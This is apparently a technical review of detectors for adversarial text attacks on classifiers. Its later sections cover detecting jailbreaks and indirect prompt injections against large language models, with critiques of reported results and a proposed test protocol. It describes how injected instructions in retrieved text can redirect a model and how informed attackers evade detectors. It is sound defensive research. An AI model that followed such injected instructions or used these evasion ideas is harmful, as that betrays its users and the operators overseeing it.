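The simplest response to a flag is to discard the text, but when attacks are rare, most of the discarded texts are genuine. A company that uses reviews to count opinions should check which genuine reviews it loses. If the detector tends to flag texts that the victim model classifies with low confidence, discarding them would remove mixed and sarcastic reviews more often than enthusiastic ones, which would bias the count.

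Human review avoids this, but the number of flags has to fit the time reviewers have. Requiring a second detector to agree can reduce that number. If one detector wrongly flags 10% of benign texts and another wrongly flags 5%, both would wrongly flag the same text 0.5% of the time if their mistakes were independent. Two detectors that both measure fragility will often make the same mistakes, so the real rate would be higher. A fragility detector and one that looks for unusual words, such as FGWS, are more likely to make different mistakes, but the pair would miss attacks that use common words.

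TextShield tries to repair flagged texts. Its corrector looks at the plain-gradient importance Rᵢ of each word and treats the word as suspect if

Rᵢ > β · (R_max − R_min) + R_min

where R_max and R_min are the highest and lowest scores and β is 0.4. It replaces each suspect word with its most frequent synonym, and the victim model classifies the new text. Suppose the words of "The film was severely terrible" have importance scores of 0.10, 0.30, 0.10, 0.50 and 0.90. The cut-off is 0.4 × 0.80 + 0.10 = 0.42, so the corrector replaces "severely" and "terrible".

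Shen and colleagues' explanation of β reverses the direction of their formula, so the formula is the one to follow when tuning β. They write that β = 0 makes only the most important word suspect and β = 1 makes every word suspect. In the formula, β = 0 makes every word suspect except those with the lowest score, and β = 1 makes none suspect.

The corrector works well on the attacks in TextShield's main tests. These are the victim's accuracies with BERT, before and after adding TextShield:

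| Texts | IMDB, no defence | IMDB, TextShield | AG News, no defence | AG News, TextShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 92.3% | 88.3% | 94.6% | 94.0% |
| TextFooler | 28.0% | 86.5% | 45.5% | 89.5% |
| PWWS | 40.7% | 88.6% | 68.0% | 90.0% |
| Genetic | 40.0% | 90.5% | 58.5% | 90.0% |
| IGA | 24.5% | 88.4% | 66.5% | 90.2% |

The undefended model gets many of the attacked texts right, so these test sets must include failed attacks. After allowing for those, TextShield corrects the model's predictions for a net 69% to 85% of successful attacks. It does much worse against BERT-Attack, with only 63.0% to 64.5% accuracy on three datasets, even though Shen and colleagues included BERT-Attack examples in the training data for that test. In the eight attack results above, TextShield also beats SEM by only 0.2 to 3.2 points. SEM is a 2021 method that trains the victim model to treat synonyms alike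 and needs no detector.

Shen and colleagues also tried other ways of choosing which words to replace. Replacing only verbs lowered accuracy by 13 to 16 points, rare words by 7 to 11, and all nouns and verbs by 6 to 7. Choosing words by gradient clearly works best, but replacing all nouns and verbs works fairly well even though that choice ignores the victim model. Testing random replacements would show how much of the repair depends on finding the attacker's edits, since almost any change might restore the label of a fragile text.

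False alarms can lead a corrector to turn correct labels into wrong ones. TextShield's F1 and recall on IMDB imply that its detector flags roughly 5% to 9% of benign reviews. If it flags about the same share here, a four-point loss in accuracy means that between two-fifths and four-fifths of the flagged benign reviews go from the right label to the wrong one, probably because the corrector replaces the words that express the review's opinion.

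Whether correction is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are. On IMDB, TextShield lowers accuracy by 4.0 points on benign reviews and raises it by 58.5 points on reviews altered by TextFooler. Overall accuracy therefore improves only if more than 4.0/(4.0 + 58.5), or 6.4%, of the reviews come from the attack. If 1% do, overall accuracy falls by about 3.4 points. On AG News the break-even share is 1.3%, but that figure is based on a benign loss of only 0.6 points, or six texts in 1,000. In a second test, on texts that people had checked, the benign loss was 2.0 points, which raises the break-even share to about 4%.

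An operator might accept lower overall accuracy if one successful attack does more harm than several ordinary mistakes, as in a filter for fraudulent messages. For routine opinion counts with few attacks, it would be better to keep the victim model's labels and have a person review only the texts with the highest detector scores.

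## Testing on unfamiliar attacks and informed attackers

GPS's average accuracy of 88.5% comes from tests that match its training conditions. After deployment, attackers may use new methods, the incoming texts may differ from the training data, and engineers may replace the victim model. Researchers can test all three changes with existing attacks and datasets. Attackers may also learn about the detector, which requires a different kind of test because they can then adapt their attacks to it.

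*Transfer loss* measures how much lower a detector scores because it was trained for a different condition. It is the score of a detector trained for the test condition minus the score of the transferred one. Suppose a detector trained on attack A scores 90% on A and 80% on attack B. If a detector trained on B also scores 80% on B, the transfer loss is zero, and it would be a mistake to attribute the first detector's 10-point drop to unfamiliarity when B is just harder to detect.

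### A new attack

Tuck and Verma trained GPS on one attack at a time, using IMDB and Yelp reviews, and tested it on the others. They list the F1 scores in pairs, but a grid makes the transfer losses easier to see:

| Trained on | Tested on DeepWordBug | Tested on TextFooler | Tested on BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | 94.3% | 87.5% | 64.9% |
| TextFooler | 91.5% | 90.4% | 83.9% |
| BERT-Attack | 86.2% | 87.5% | 84.4% |

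The worst result is for a detector trained on DeepWordBug's misspellings, which scores 94.3% on that attack but 64.9% on BERT-Attack's word swaps. About ten points of that drop arise because BERT-Attack is harder to detect, as even a detector trained on it scores only 84.4%. The remaining 19.5 points are the transfer loss, which is still by far the largest in the grid.

The detector's F1 of 64.9% on BERT-Attack is slightly below the 66.7% it would get by flagging every text in a balanced test. Flagging everything would produce only false alarms, whereas this detector's errors are probably mostly missed attacks. Its F1 of 94.3% on DeepWordBug implies a false-positive rate of at most 12%. If the rate is similar on the benign reviews in the BERT-Attack test, its recall there is between 48% and 54%. It would then miss about half of the attacks, and an operator who monitored only false alarms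 would not notice.

Tuck and Verma explain this result by saying that DeepWordBug is the weakest of the three attacks and that training on a weak attack does not prepare a detector for a strong one. They call it weak based on detection accuracy, which measures how easily detectors catch an attack, not how often the attack fools the victim. Even by that measure, the ranking depends on the detector, because DeepWordBug was the hardest of the three for the sharpness detector to catch.

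The grid doesn't fit the explanation well either. Detectors trained on DeepWordBug and on BERT-Attack both score 87.5% on TextFooler, so training on the supposedly weaker attack didn't hurt performance there. Moving from TextFooler to the harder-to-detect BERT-Attack lowers the score by only half a point.

Other studies also give evidence against it. The TextDefense paper reports that when attackers could change at most 20% of the words, DeepWordBug succeeded against BERT on 62.3% of texts and BERT-Attack on 61.3%. The TextShield paper reports that TextFooler is much stronger than the two genetic attacks but easier to detect, and concludes that an attack's strength is not positively related to how hard it is to detect.

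A better explanation may be how similar the attacks are. DeepWordBug produces misspellings, TextFooler often picks odd synonyms, and BERT-Attack picks words that fit the context. GPS loses 0.5 to 2.9 points when it is trained on one attack and tested on its neighbour in that order. Between DeepWordBug and BERT-Attack, it loses 19.5 points in one direction and 8.1 in the other. Misspelled words tend to split into more tokens, which raises their importance scores in GPS, so a detector trained on them may rely on higher scores than BERT-Attack's ordinary words produce. Comparing the average scores of edited words under each attack would test this.

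If an operator can train GPS on only one of these attacks, TextFooler is the safest choice, with a loss of at most 2.8 points on the other two. Training on a mixture is probably better, but Tuck and Verma don't report training on two attacks and testing on the third.

The same experiment included their versions of TextShield and the sharpness detector. TextShield's largest loss also came when it was trained on DeepWordBug and tested on BERT-Attack, but it was only 7.8 points. The sharpness detector lost almost nothing on any new attack, because it learns only a threshold from adversarial examples, and similar thresholds suit all three attacks. Both beat GPS in the transfer from DeepWordBug to BERT-Attack, but GPS was best or joint best in the other five.

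### Why WDR's scores fall on some new attacks

Mosca and colleagues trained WDR on PWWS attacks against DistilBERT and tested it on other attacks without retraining. They averaged the results over 30 random splits of the training data. The false-positive rates below are estimates from the F1 and recall they report for IMDB reviews.

| Attack in the test | F1 | Recall | Implied false-positive rate |
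|---|---|---|---|
| PWWS (familiar) | 92.1% | 94.2% | 10% |
| TextFooler | 94.2% | 97.3% | 9% |
| IGA | 88.5% | 95.5% | 18% |
| BAE | 88.0% | 96.3% | 20% |

WDR caught a larger share of adversarial reviews from each of the three unfamiliar attacks than from the familiar one. F1 fell on IGA and BAE only because false alarms roughly doubled. A new attack doesn't change benign text, so the benign reviews must have differed between tests. Mosca and colleagues create one adversarial version of each original, so the benign half of a test probably consists of the reviews on which that attack succeeded. BAE fails often, and the reviews on which it succeeds are likely to be ones the victim model was already unsure about.

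If so, WDR transfers to new word-level attacks better than its F1 scores suggest, but it raises many false alarms on benign texts that are already fragile. Testing every attack with the same benign texts would separate the two effects.

Detectors that read the text itself seem to lose more performance on unfamiliar attacks. In the TextDefense paper, Shen and colleagues compared their method with TextShield, a translation model trained to turn adversarial text back into the original. (The gradient-based detector of the same name is unrelated.) They trained TextShield on TextBugger, which mixes misspellings and word swaps, and on TextFooler. On Amazon reviews, its F1 was 96.8% against TextBugger and 94.4% against TextFooler, but 84.6% against PWWS, which it wasn't trained on. TextDefense scored between 92.5% and 93.3% on all three. It only needs a threshold to be set, but its scores here use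 the best threshold in hindsight.

### Leaving the tested attack out

In all of their main tests, Shen and colleagues test the gradient-based TextShield on an attack it was not trained on. To test it on the genetic attack, for example, they train it on IGA, PWWS and TextFooler. Its high F1 scores in these tests are therefore more impressive than equal scores on familiar attacks would be.

However, the training data always includes an attack closely related to the omitted one, such as IGA for the genetic attack or TextFooler for PWWS. A stricter test would omit both genetic attacks, or both greedy ones. Shen and colleagues also don't report scores with the tested attack included in training, so it is unknown how much omitting it lowers the scores.

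### Attacks on whole sentences

A *sentence-level attack* rewrites or inserts whole sentences instead of swapping single words. It can rephrase a sentence or rearrange its words, so the edited text may contain no word-for-word substitutions.

Shen and colleagues tested TextShield on two sentence-level attacks, PAWS and T3, and on Visual, a character-level attack that replaces letters with similar-looking symbols. The table gives the range of F1 scores over AG News, IMDB and Yelp, with BERT as the victim model.

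| Attack | TextShield | WDR | FGWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAWS (sentences) | 80.3–80.9% | 73.4–77.2% | 65.4–70.2% |
| T3 (sentences) | 76.9–81.4% | 73.0–75.0% | 60.4–70.0% |
| Visual (characters) | 84.9–85.1% | 80.0–81.7% | 70.1–78.0% |

TextShield scores roughly ten points lower on sentence-level attacks than on word swaps, but its lead over WDR is wider than in most of the word-swap tests. This suggests that gradient-based detection depends less than WDR on the edit being concentrated in a few words. A rephrased sentence may contain no single word whose removal restores the original label. Because adversarial text is generally fragile, many of the word scores could still rise a little, which would explain why all three detectors keep some of their accuracy.

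Shen and colleagues think sentence-level edits are harder to detect because they are more complex and affect meaning at a higher level. They don't say whether the detector's training data included these attacks. If it did, the scores measure how well the detector catches familiar sentence-level attacks, and unfamiliar ones could be harder to detect.

Huber and colleagues tested the Shapley-value detector only on PWWS, a word-level attack, and they say it is unclear how well word-level explanations would work against paraphrased sentences. Tuck and Verma tested three attacks, none of them sentence-level.

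### A new dataset

Tuck and Verma trained GPS on all three attacks against RoBERTa, using either IMDB or Yelp reviews, and tested it on the other dataset. The transfer loss was 2.4 points from Yelp to IMDB and 2.8 points from IMDB to Yelp. These losses are small, but the datasets are similar, since both contain long reviews and use two labels. Tuck and Verma didn't test transfer between reviews and news.

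The sharpness detector lost 13.1 and 14.8 points in the same tests. It learns only a threshold, so almost all of that loss must come from a threshold that suits one dataset and not the other. If the operator notices the problem, resetting the threshold would recover most of the lost accuracy, which makes the detector less fragile than it appears in these tests.

WDR also worked in the harder case, where the detector is trained on one dataset and tested on another. Mosca and colleagues found that a detector trained on IMDB reviews scored 93.1% on AG News, compared with 93.6% for one trained on AG News. In the other direction, a detector trained on AG News scored 91.4% on IMDB, compared with 92.1% for one trained on IMDB. Switching between long reviews with two labels and short news items with four topics therefore lowered the score by less than a point, at least for PWWS attacks on DistilBERT.

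WDR did much worse on Rotten Tomatoes, a collection of very short film reviews:

| Attack on Rotten Tomatoes | F1, trained on IMDB | F1, trained on AG News |
|---|---|---|
| PWWS | 74.1% | 75.8% |
| IGA | 70.4% | 73.7% |
| BAE | 68.5% | 71.0% |

The detector trained on IMDB still had 82% to 90% recall, but its implied false-positive rates were 36% to 47%, so the main problem with short texts is false alarms.

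Without a detector trained on Rotten Tomatoes for comparison, the transfer loss is unknown, but most of the drop probably has another cause. Huber and colleagues trained a detector on SST-2, which draws on the same collection of reviews, and it reached only 77% on its own test set. Retraining WDR on short reviews might help a little, but they would still contain limited evidence of an attack.

The Shapley-value detector transferred badly. The table shows its F1 scores against PWWS, using a neural network as the detector:

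| Trained on | Tested on IMDB | Tested on SST-2 |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 96% | 56% |
| SST-2 | 42% | 75% |
| Yelp | 71% | 66% |

Only the detector trained on Yelp and tested on IMDB clearly beats flagging every text. Huber and colleagues acknowledge that the results depend heavily on the pair of datasets. The format of the traces could be partly responsible. Their network learns separate weights for each of 100 word positions, but half of the SST-2 passages have 16 words or fewer. A detector trained on SST-2 therefore gets mostly padding in the later positions and learns little about how to use real scores there. IMDB and Yelp reviews usually fill all 100 positions. WDR avoids this problem by sorting the scores, and GPS by using the same weights at every position. The explanation is incomplete, though, because it doesn't show why training on Yelp transfers to SST-2 better than training on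 IMDB does.

Shen and colleagues tested TextDefense under a different dataset change, in which the victim model also had to classify unfamiliar text. For example, they attacked a model trained on Amazon reviews while it classified IMDB reviews. Across six such dataset pairs and three attacks, TextDefense's AUC was between 0.89 and 0.98, so adversarial texts still tended to have higher scores than benign ones. But AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, so these results don't show whether a threshold chosen on Amazon reviews would work on IMDB reviews.

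### A new victim model

When Tuck and Verma moved GPS between victim models, F1 fell going from RoBERTa to DeBERTa and rose going the other way. Most of this apparent asymmetry arises because attacks on DeBERTa are harder for GPS to detect, whichever model it was trained on. On DeBERTa, the detector trained on RoBERTa scores 82.7%, and even the one trained on DeBERTa scores only 85.2%, so the transfer loss is 2.5 points. In the other direction it is 0.6 points. Tuck and Verma attribute the asymmetry partly to DeBERTa's greater capacity, but these losses make that explanation mostly unnecessary.

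Mosca and colleagues moved WDR from DistilBERT to three other victims, using PWWS attacks on both datasets:

| New victim | F1, IMDB | F1, AG News |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 92.4% | 92.5% |
| LSTM | 84.1% | 94.0% |
| Convolutional network | 84.3% | 91.1% |

BERT is an easy test because DistilBERT is a compact version of it. The LSTM and the convolutional network are much less similar to DistilBERT, and the results on them depend on the dataset. The two low IMDB scores are also unstable. The 95% confidence interval for recall on the LSTM was ±8.5 points, so two detectors trained on different samples of the same data could perform quite differently on a new victim model.

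Shen and colleagues also tested TextDefense on three online sentiment classifiers. They made the attacks against another model and kept the 13% to 38% of texts that fooled the online classifiers. TextDefense's AUC on these texts was between 0.82 and 0.95, lower than in most of the Amazon and Yelp review tests in which they attacked the protected model directly.

### Why a fixed set of attacks cannot show security

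The attacks in all the tests so far did not account for the detector. TextFooler, for example, stops once the victim model's label changes, whether or not a detector would flag the result.

Let A(x) be the set of edited versions of a text x that the rules allow, y the correct label, F the victim model and D the detector. An informed attacker succeeds on x if A(x) contains at least one text x′ for which

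F(x′) ≠ y and D(x′) = benign.

Recall is measured on one member of A(x) for each original, the one that a particular attack produced. It can be 100% even if every original also has an edited version that the detector would miss. Testing more attacks covers more members, but a text of ordinary length has far too many possible edits to test them all.

Recall can fall as soon as one attacker learns about the detector. False-positive rates are less affected because people who write honest reviews have little reason to change their style in response to it. A false-positive rate measured on a good sample should therefore hold until the incoming reviews change.

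A single successful attack in an adaptive test proves that the detector has a weakness, but a failed attack doesn't rule out weaknesses that another attack could exploit. Good transfer to unfamiliar attacks doesn't rule them out either, since the designers of those attacks weren't trying to evade the detector.

The GPS and TextShield papers report no adaptive test. Mosca and colleagues don't report one for WDR either, but they name it as a priority for future work and warn that defences like theirs may inspire new attacks. The claim that GPS generalises to unseen attacks therefore covers only attacks not designed to evade GPS.

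### Two detectors tested against informed attackers

*Con-Detect* introduces an unsupervised detector that combines the contributions of the words in a text into one score, which is generally higher for adversarial text. The tests covered three attacks (TextBugger, TextFooler and PWWS), five victim architectures including BERT, and three tasks (film-review sentiment, fake-news detection and AG News topics). They also covered attackers who ignore the detector, those who are aware of it and those who adapt to it.

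The detector cut attack success from 100% to 0% in the best cases, but only to about 70% in the worst. Even in the worst cases, the attacks needed twice as many queries to the victim model and changed 50% more words. *Con-Detect* concludes that the detector is hard to evade, but that claim is too strong for a defence that can leave about 70% of attacks successful. The extra queries matter only if the operator limits how many a user can make. TextFooler alters about 13 words in an average IMDB review, so a 50% increase would bring the total to about 20. Some readers would notice the difference, but an automated filter might not.

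In the TextDefense paper, Shen and colleagues assume an attacker who knows about the detector, wants to evade it, and may change at most 20% of the words so that the text stays readable. They ran nine existing attacks under these conditions, at several detection thresholds. The table shows how often four of the attacks succeeded and how many texts withstood all nine. Recall is the share of 1,000 adversarial texts, made in advance with TextBugger and TextFooler, that the detector caught.

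| Threshold | False-positive rate | Recall on prepared attacks | TextFooler | PWWS | BERT-Attack | DeepWordBug | Withstood all nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | – | – | 82.9% | 81.3% | 61.3% | 62.3% | 8.2% |
| 0.07 | 9% | 95% | 36.7% | 31.7% | 24.0% | 15.0% | 45.0% |
| 0.06 | 11% | 97% | 30.8% | 23.3% | 20.0% | 11.5% | 53.4% |
| 0.05 | 14% | 98% | 21.0% | 16.3% | 14.6% | 5.0% | 64.6% |
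| 0.04 | 17% | 100% | 11.0% | 7.9% | 8.3% | 2.3% | 75.0% |

At the strictest threshold, the detector raises the share of texts that withstand all nine attacks from 8% to 75%, but it also wrongly flags 17% of benign texts.

The table also shows that recall on prepared attacks can overstate how well the detector stops informed attackers. At a threshold of 0.07, the detector caught 95% of prepared attacks. TextFooler succeeds on 82.9% of texts without a detector, so if 5% of its edits got through, it would succeed on about 4%. The informed version succeeded on 36.7%, roughly nine times as many. At a threshold of 0.04, the detector caught every prepared attack, but informed TextFooler attacks still succeeded on 11% of texts.

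Attackers can also succeed on more texts by combining attacks. At 0.07, no single attack succeeded on more than 36.7% of texts, but at least one of the nine succeeded on 55%. A small part of that 55% may be texts that the victim model misclassified before any attack, because the percentages imply that the last column counts 500 texts and the others only 480. These would be too few to explain the gap. Adding a tenth attack could raise the combined figure but not lower it.

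The limit on changed words also has a large effect. When Shen and colleagues compare TextDefense with adversarial training, they report attack success rates at the 0.06 threshold of 54.2% for TextBugger, 59.5% for TextFooler and 45.8% for PWWS, about twice the rates in their main adaptive test. TextBugger changed 42% of the words on average in the comparison, so the 20% limit didn't apply, although they present the two tests as the same. Without that limit, informed attackers beat TextDefense about half the time. The two adversarially trained models did worse, with attacks succeeding between 67% and 87% of the time, but they don't flag benign texts by mistake.

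In a separate experiment, Shen and colleagues also found that TextDefense works much less well on adversarial texts that the victim misclassifies with high confidence. In the hardest condition, its average AUC was 0.64, where 0.5 is chance. The attacks also succeeded less often in that condition, and a language model classified only 22% to 33% of the edited texts as grammatically acceptable. Shen and colleagues argue that a text with 41% of its words changed no longer counts as adversarial. This argument is fair for TextBugger but doesn't apply to PWWS, which still succeeded on 57% of texts while changing about 16% of the words.

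These results don't transfer directly to GPS or TextShield, which use trained networks instead of a threshold on one number. That difference could make them harder or easier to attack. But informed attackers substantially reduced the protection from both detectors tested against them, so until GPS and TextShield are tested the same way, it is safer to assume that they would also lose some protection.

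### A test protocol

1. Train the detector, set its threshold for a chosen false-positive rate, and freeze both before running any of the tests below.
2. Choose one set of benign texts for each dataset and use it with every attack. Include texts that the victim model misclassifies or classifies with low confidence, and report false alarms on them separately.
3. Change one condition at a time, then all three together:

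| Change | Train on | Test on | Baseline for the transfer loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | All families of attack except one | The omitted family | A detector trained on every family |
| Dataset | IMDB and Yelp | AG News | A detector trained on AG News |
| Victim model | Attacks on RoBERTa | Attacks on DeBERTa | A detector trained on attacks on DeBERTa |
| All three | The first set of conditions | The second set of conditions | A detector trained on the second set |

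4. Omit whole families of attack: misspellings, greedy synonym swaps, words proposed by a language model, genetic searches and sentence-level rewriting.
5. Report recall, the false-positive rate and AUC for every test. If AUC holds up but the false-positive rate shifts, reset the threshold on benign texts from the new condition and report results before and after.
6. Repeat the training with several data splits and starting weights, and give the range of results.
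7. For the informed attacker, write down the limits in advance: what the attacker knows about the detector, whether the attacker sees its verdicts, how many queries are allowed and what share of the words may change. Test at least two limits on changed words.
8. Give the attack to people who did not build the detector, and let them revise it after seeing their first results. Publish the success rates, but keep working examples and methods between the testers and the operator.
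9. Have human readers check a sample of the successful texts. A text that no longer has its original meaning doesn't count as a success.
10. Report the share of originals on which at least one informed attack succeeded, next to the false-positive rate at the same threshold. Describe that share as a minimum, since a better attack could raise it.
11. Run the informed attack again whenever the victim model, the detector or the threshold changes.

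## Applying the approach to prompts for large language models

A sentiment classifier has only a few possible outputs, so a word's importance is its effect on one label. A large language model (LLM) writes a response one token at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. To score the words of a prompt, one must first choose which part of this output to explain. Several recent detectors avoid this choice by using signals that don't measure word importance.

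### How prompt attacks differ from word swaps

An LLM in a product usually receives a *system prompt* with the operator's instructions, then the user's message, and sometimes text from web pages, emails or tools. A *jailbreak* is a prompt designed to make the model answer a request it would normally refuse. An *indirect prompt injection* is an instruction that an attacker places in retrieved text, so that a model summarising a web page, for example, follows the attacker's instruction instead of the user's.

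Both kinds of attack often add a continuous passage instead of swapping scattered words. WDR and GPS hide one word at a time, which is poorly suited to a passage. An instruction to ignore the user and print "Yes" still works without the word "user", so each word can look unimportant even though the whole passage controls the response.

Word-swapped text is usually fragile, meaning that small changes to its wording can undo the attack. A hand-written injection may not be, because it is an ordinary sentence that the model may follow with high confidence. Machine-optimised jailbreaks are probably more fragile than hand-written injections, because a search has fitted them to exact tokens.

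Hiding each token in turn and rerunning the model also takes a lot of computation, as *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) points out. A résumé of 1,268 tokens, the average length in one of the tests below, would need more than 1,200 runs of a model that typically has at least 50 times as many parameters as RoBERTa.

It is also less clear what to put in a hidden word's place. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) replaces words with a [MASK] token and argues that this removes their meaning without giving the model unfamiliar input. I doubt this holds for an LLM trained without such a placeholder.

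An attack on a classifier succeeds when the label changes, but an LLM can receive a jailbreak prompt and still refuse. *TERM* (2026) labels a prompt as positive if it comes from a jailbreak dataset, whether or not the response is unsafe. *BASIS* (2026) trains separate classifiers for the presence of an injection and for its success. Importance scores are better suited to detecting success, since an injection that the model ignores should have little influence on the response.

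### Choosing what the scores should explain

The most direct replacement for the label is the response that the model actually gave. If the prompt is p and the response consists of tokens r₁ to rₘ, its log probability is

log P(r | p) = Σₜ log P(rₜ | p, r₁, …, rₜ₋₁)

and the importance of a passage s is

log P(r | p) − log P(r | p without s).

Suppose a response has a log probability of −5. Removing the user's request lowers it to −12, and removing a sentence from a retrieved page lowers it to −40. The score is the size of the drop, so the request scores 7 and the sentence scores 35. The model can compute the probabilities of all the tokens in a fixed response at once, so it only has to run once for each removal and doesn't have to generate new text.

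*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) also uses the probability of the response, but it keeps the token's position in the prompt and treats its content as unknown, instead of deleting the token or inserting a placeholder. Any token in the vocabulary could be in that position.

Scoring only the first token of the response takes less computation. *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* (2025) adds an affirmative instruction before the prompt and measures how much the instruction contributes to the tokens that follow. Jailbreaks and benign prompts differed more on the first token than on the first five or ten. However, *Localize and Neutralize* (2026), which deals with injections hidden in images, shows that first-token gradients can mislead. If the attacker's intended response begins with the same word as the normal one, the gradient mostly reflects ordinary word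 prediction rather than the attack.

A defender could also compare the probability that the response begins with a refusal to the probability that it begins with an agreement. This would be the closest equivalent of WDR's margin, but it makes sense only for jailbreaks, because an injection may ask for a harmless phrase that the model has no reason to refuse.

A span's influence on the output isn't enough to suggest a prompt injection, because a summary should depend on the page it summarises. *CausalArmor* (2026) removes one span of the input at a time to check whether an untrusted span has more influence than the user's request. This comparison probably works better for actions, such as sending an email, than for the wording of a summary, which the page may influence more than the request does even without an attack.

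Gradients can reduce the computation needed for such scores. *RTBAS* (2025) uses them to estimate how much masking each input token would change the loss for each output word. Across 2,416 labelled examples, importance shifted from the user's prompt to the tool's output when the model followed an injection. The scores came from OPT-125m, a very small language model, which suggests that a defender might not need access to the LLM's own gradients.

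### Importance, surprise and uncertainty

Many detectors for prompts use quantities that are easier to compute than importance. The *surprise* of token xₜ is −log P(xₜ | earlier tokens), which is high when the model considered the token unlikely. *Next-token entropy* measures how unsure the model was before it saw the token:

Hₜ = −Σᵥ P(v | earlier tokens) · log P(v | earlier tokens)

where v runs over the vocabulary. If the model gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, the entropy is 0.33, whichever of them comes next. The surprise is 0.11 for the likely token and 2.30 for the unlikely one.

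Neither quantity depends on the response. In "Summarise this email, reference 7Q4X", the reference code is surprising but hardly affects the summary, while "Summarise" is an ordinary opening word that determines the task.

| Signal | What it measures | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the response's probability when a passage is missing | The passage's effect on the response | Importance |
| Gradient of the response's loss | An estimate of that effect | Approximate importance |
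| Attention weights | How much the response draws on each input token | Indirect evidence of importance |
| Negative log probability, perplexity | How unlikely the text is | Surprise |
| Next-token entropy | How unsure the model is about what comes next | Uncertainty |
| Internal activations | How a model represents the text | None of these |

Attention is the hardest case to classify. It shows which tokens a response draws on, but *Learning to Attribute with Attention* notes that earlier research often found attention weights unreliable as explanations. The weak results of attention rollout in GPS are consistent with this.

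### Monitoring entropy for a sustained change

The usual statistical filter for jailbreaks is *perplexity*, the exponential of a text's average surprise. It catches suffixes that look like gibberish, but newer attacks optimise their suffixes to read fluently. Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, look instead for a lasting rise in entropy partway through the prompt. Their detector, CPD Online, needs no training:

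1. Record the LLM's entropy at each token of the system prompt. Take the median μ and a robust measure of spread σ, based on the median distance from μ.
2. Standardise the entropy at each token of the user's message: zₜ = (Hₜ − μ)/σ.
3. Keep a running total that can't fall below zero: Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k), with W₀ = 0. The main tests use k = 0.
4. Flag the prompt if W reaches a threshold h. The estimated start of the attack is the token after the last point at which W was zero.

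Suppose the standardised entropies are −0.5, 0.8, −1.0 and 0.2 for the four tokens of the user's request, then 1.0, 1.5, 0.5 and 1.2 for the four tokens of an attacker's suffix. The running total W is 0, 0.8, 0, 0.2, 1.2, 2.7, 3.2 and 4.4. With h = 4, the detector raises an alarm at the eighth token. W was last zero at the third token, so the estimated start of the suffix is the fourth, one token too early.

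For each of six LLMs with 7 to 14 billion parameters, Alshaalan and Rodrigues used 1,012 jailbreaks from five attack families and 1,012 benign questions. They matched the perplexities of the benign questions to those of the fluent attacks so that ordinary perplexity could not tell jailbreaks from benign questions, and its AUC was between 0.46 and 0.51. The stronger baseline was *windowed perplexity*, which scores a prompt by its most surprising stretch.

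CPD Online had F1 scores of 0.77 to 0.85, compared with 0.74 to 0.83 for the best window size on each model. The lead was eight points on LLaMA-2-7B but almost zero on Vicuna-7B. CPD Online's F1 had a standard deviation of 4 to 11 points across the five test folds, so the smaller leads could be due to chance.

False alarms are common at these settings. On LLaMA-2-7B, 20.5% of the flagged prompts were benign. Together with the F1 of 0.82, this implies a false-positive rate of about 22%. The other 79.6% of flags were on jailbreaks, and all of those alarms came inside the suffix rather than before it. A windowed filter often fired too early or on a window that straddled the start of the suffix.

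The accumulation step matters more than the choice of signal:

| F1 on LLaMA-2-7B | Surprise | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Running total | 0.874 | 0.818 |
| Highest single token | 0.734 | 0.699 |

Surprise beats entropy by almost six points, but Alshaalan and Rodrigues use entropy in the rest of their work. They explain that the system prompt provides a baseline for entropy but not for surprise. It isn't obvious why it can't provide one for surprise, since the LLM also assigns a probability to every token of the system prompt.

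Adding up neighbouring scores improves F1 by 12 to 14 points, which is stronger evidence for using sequence information than any result from the word-swap detectors. The gain makes sense for a suffix, where many suspicious tokens are adjacent. However, it is measured against a single extreme value, and a simple average of surprise had already been ruled out because the perplexities were matched.

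Mean F1 was only 0.45 to 0.49 on attack families not used to set the threshold, slightly below that of windowed perplexity. Much of this drop probably comes from class imbalance, since each held-out family has 100 to 312 jailbreaks, apparently tested against all 1,012 benign prompts. Even if the detector kept the recall and false-positive rate implied for LLaMA-2-7B in the main test, F1 would average about 0.56. AUC stayed high, at 0.87 to 0.90 with a more sensitive setting of k, so the detector still ranks unfamiliar attacks above most benign prompts. However, it has no clear advantage over windowed perplexity, which is simpler.

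CPD Online is more convincing as a first stage. It reuses probabilities that the LLM already computes, whereas LLaMA Guard, a separate safety model, takes about half a second per prompt. In a stream of 17,297 prompts, 4.2% of them jailbreaks, sending LLaMA Guard only the prompts with CPD scores above a threshold avoided 42% of the calls. F1 was 0.82, compared with 0.81 for LLaMA Guard alone. Of the thresholds that preserved F1, this one avoided the most calls. The threshold with the highest F1 avoided 22%.

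The tests cover only optimised suffixes added to a user's message. Alshaalan and Rodrigues leave injections in retrieved text to future work, and they warn that an informed attacker might search for suffixes that barely change the entropy.

Other detectors use entropy differently. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) measures it in the LLM's middle layers and looks for trends across the prompt. *TERM* compares each of six signals with a threshold chosen to keep the false-positive rate at or below 5% on the training data. No single signal was quickest for every kind of attack. On two models, the entropy of the attention weights caught many prompts from three jailbreak sources early. For prompts written in cipher, a score for departures from the recent average rose rapidly on all three models.

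### Attention features for injected instructions

*Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Zhong, Miao and colleagues, 2025) introduces Rennervate, a detector that classifies every token of the retrieved text as injected or clean. It uses the attention weights from the first response tokens (up to 32) to each input token. In a model with 32 layers and 32 heads per layer, this gives up to 32 × 32 × 32 = 32,768 numbers per input token.

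A small network combines these numbers across response tokens and then across attention heads, using learned weights and keeping the weighted mean and standard deviation each time. Further layers produce one logit for "clean" and one for "injected". The detector then averages the logits over five neighbouring tokens and flags the text if more than five tokens in a row are classified as injected. Deleting those tokens lets the LLM continue with the user's task.

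The printed algorithm records the length of a run only when a clean token follows it, so it would miss an injection at the end of the text. The released code may well handle this case, since Rennervate also does well against attacks that generate suffixes, but anyone reimplementing the algorithm should check this case.

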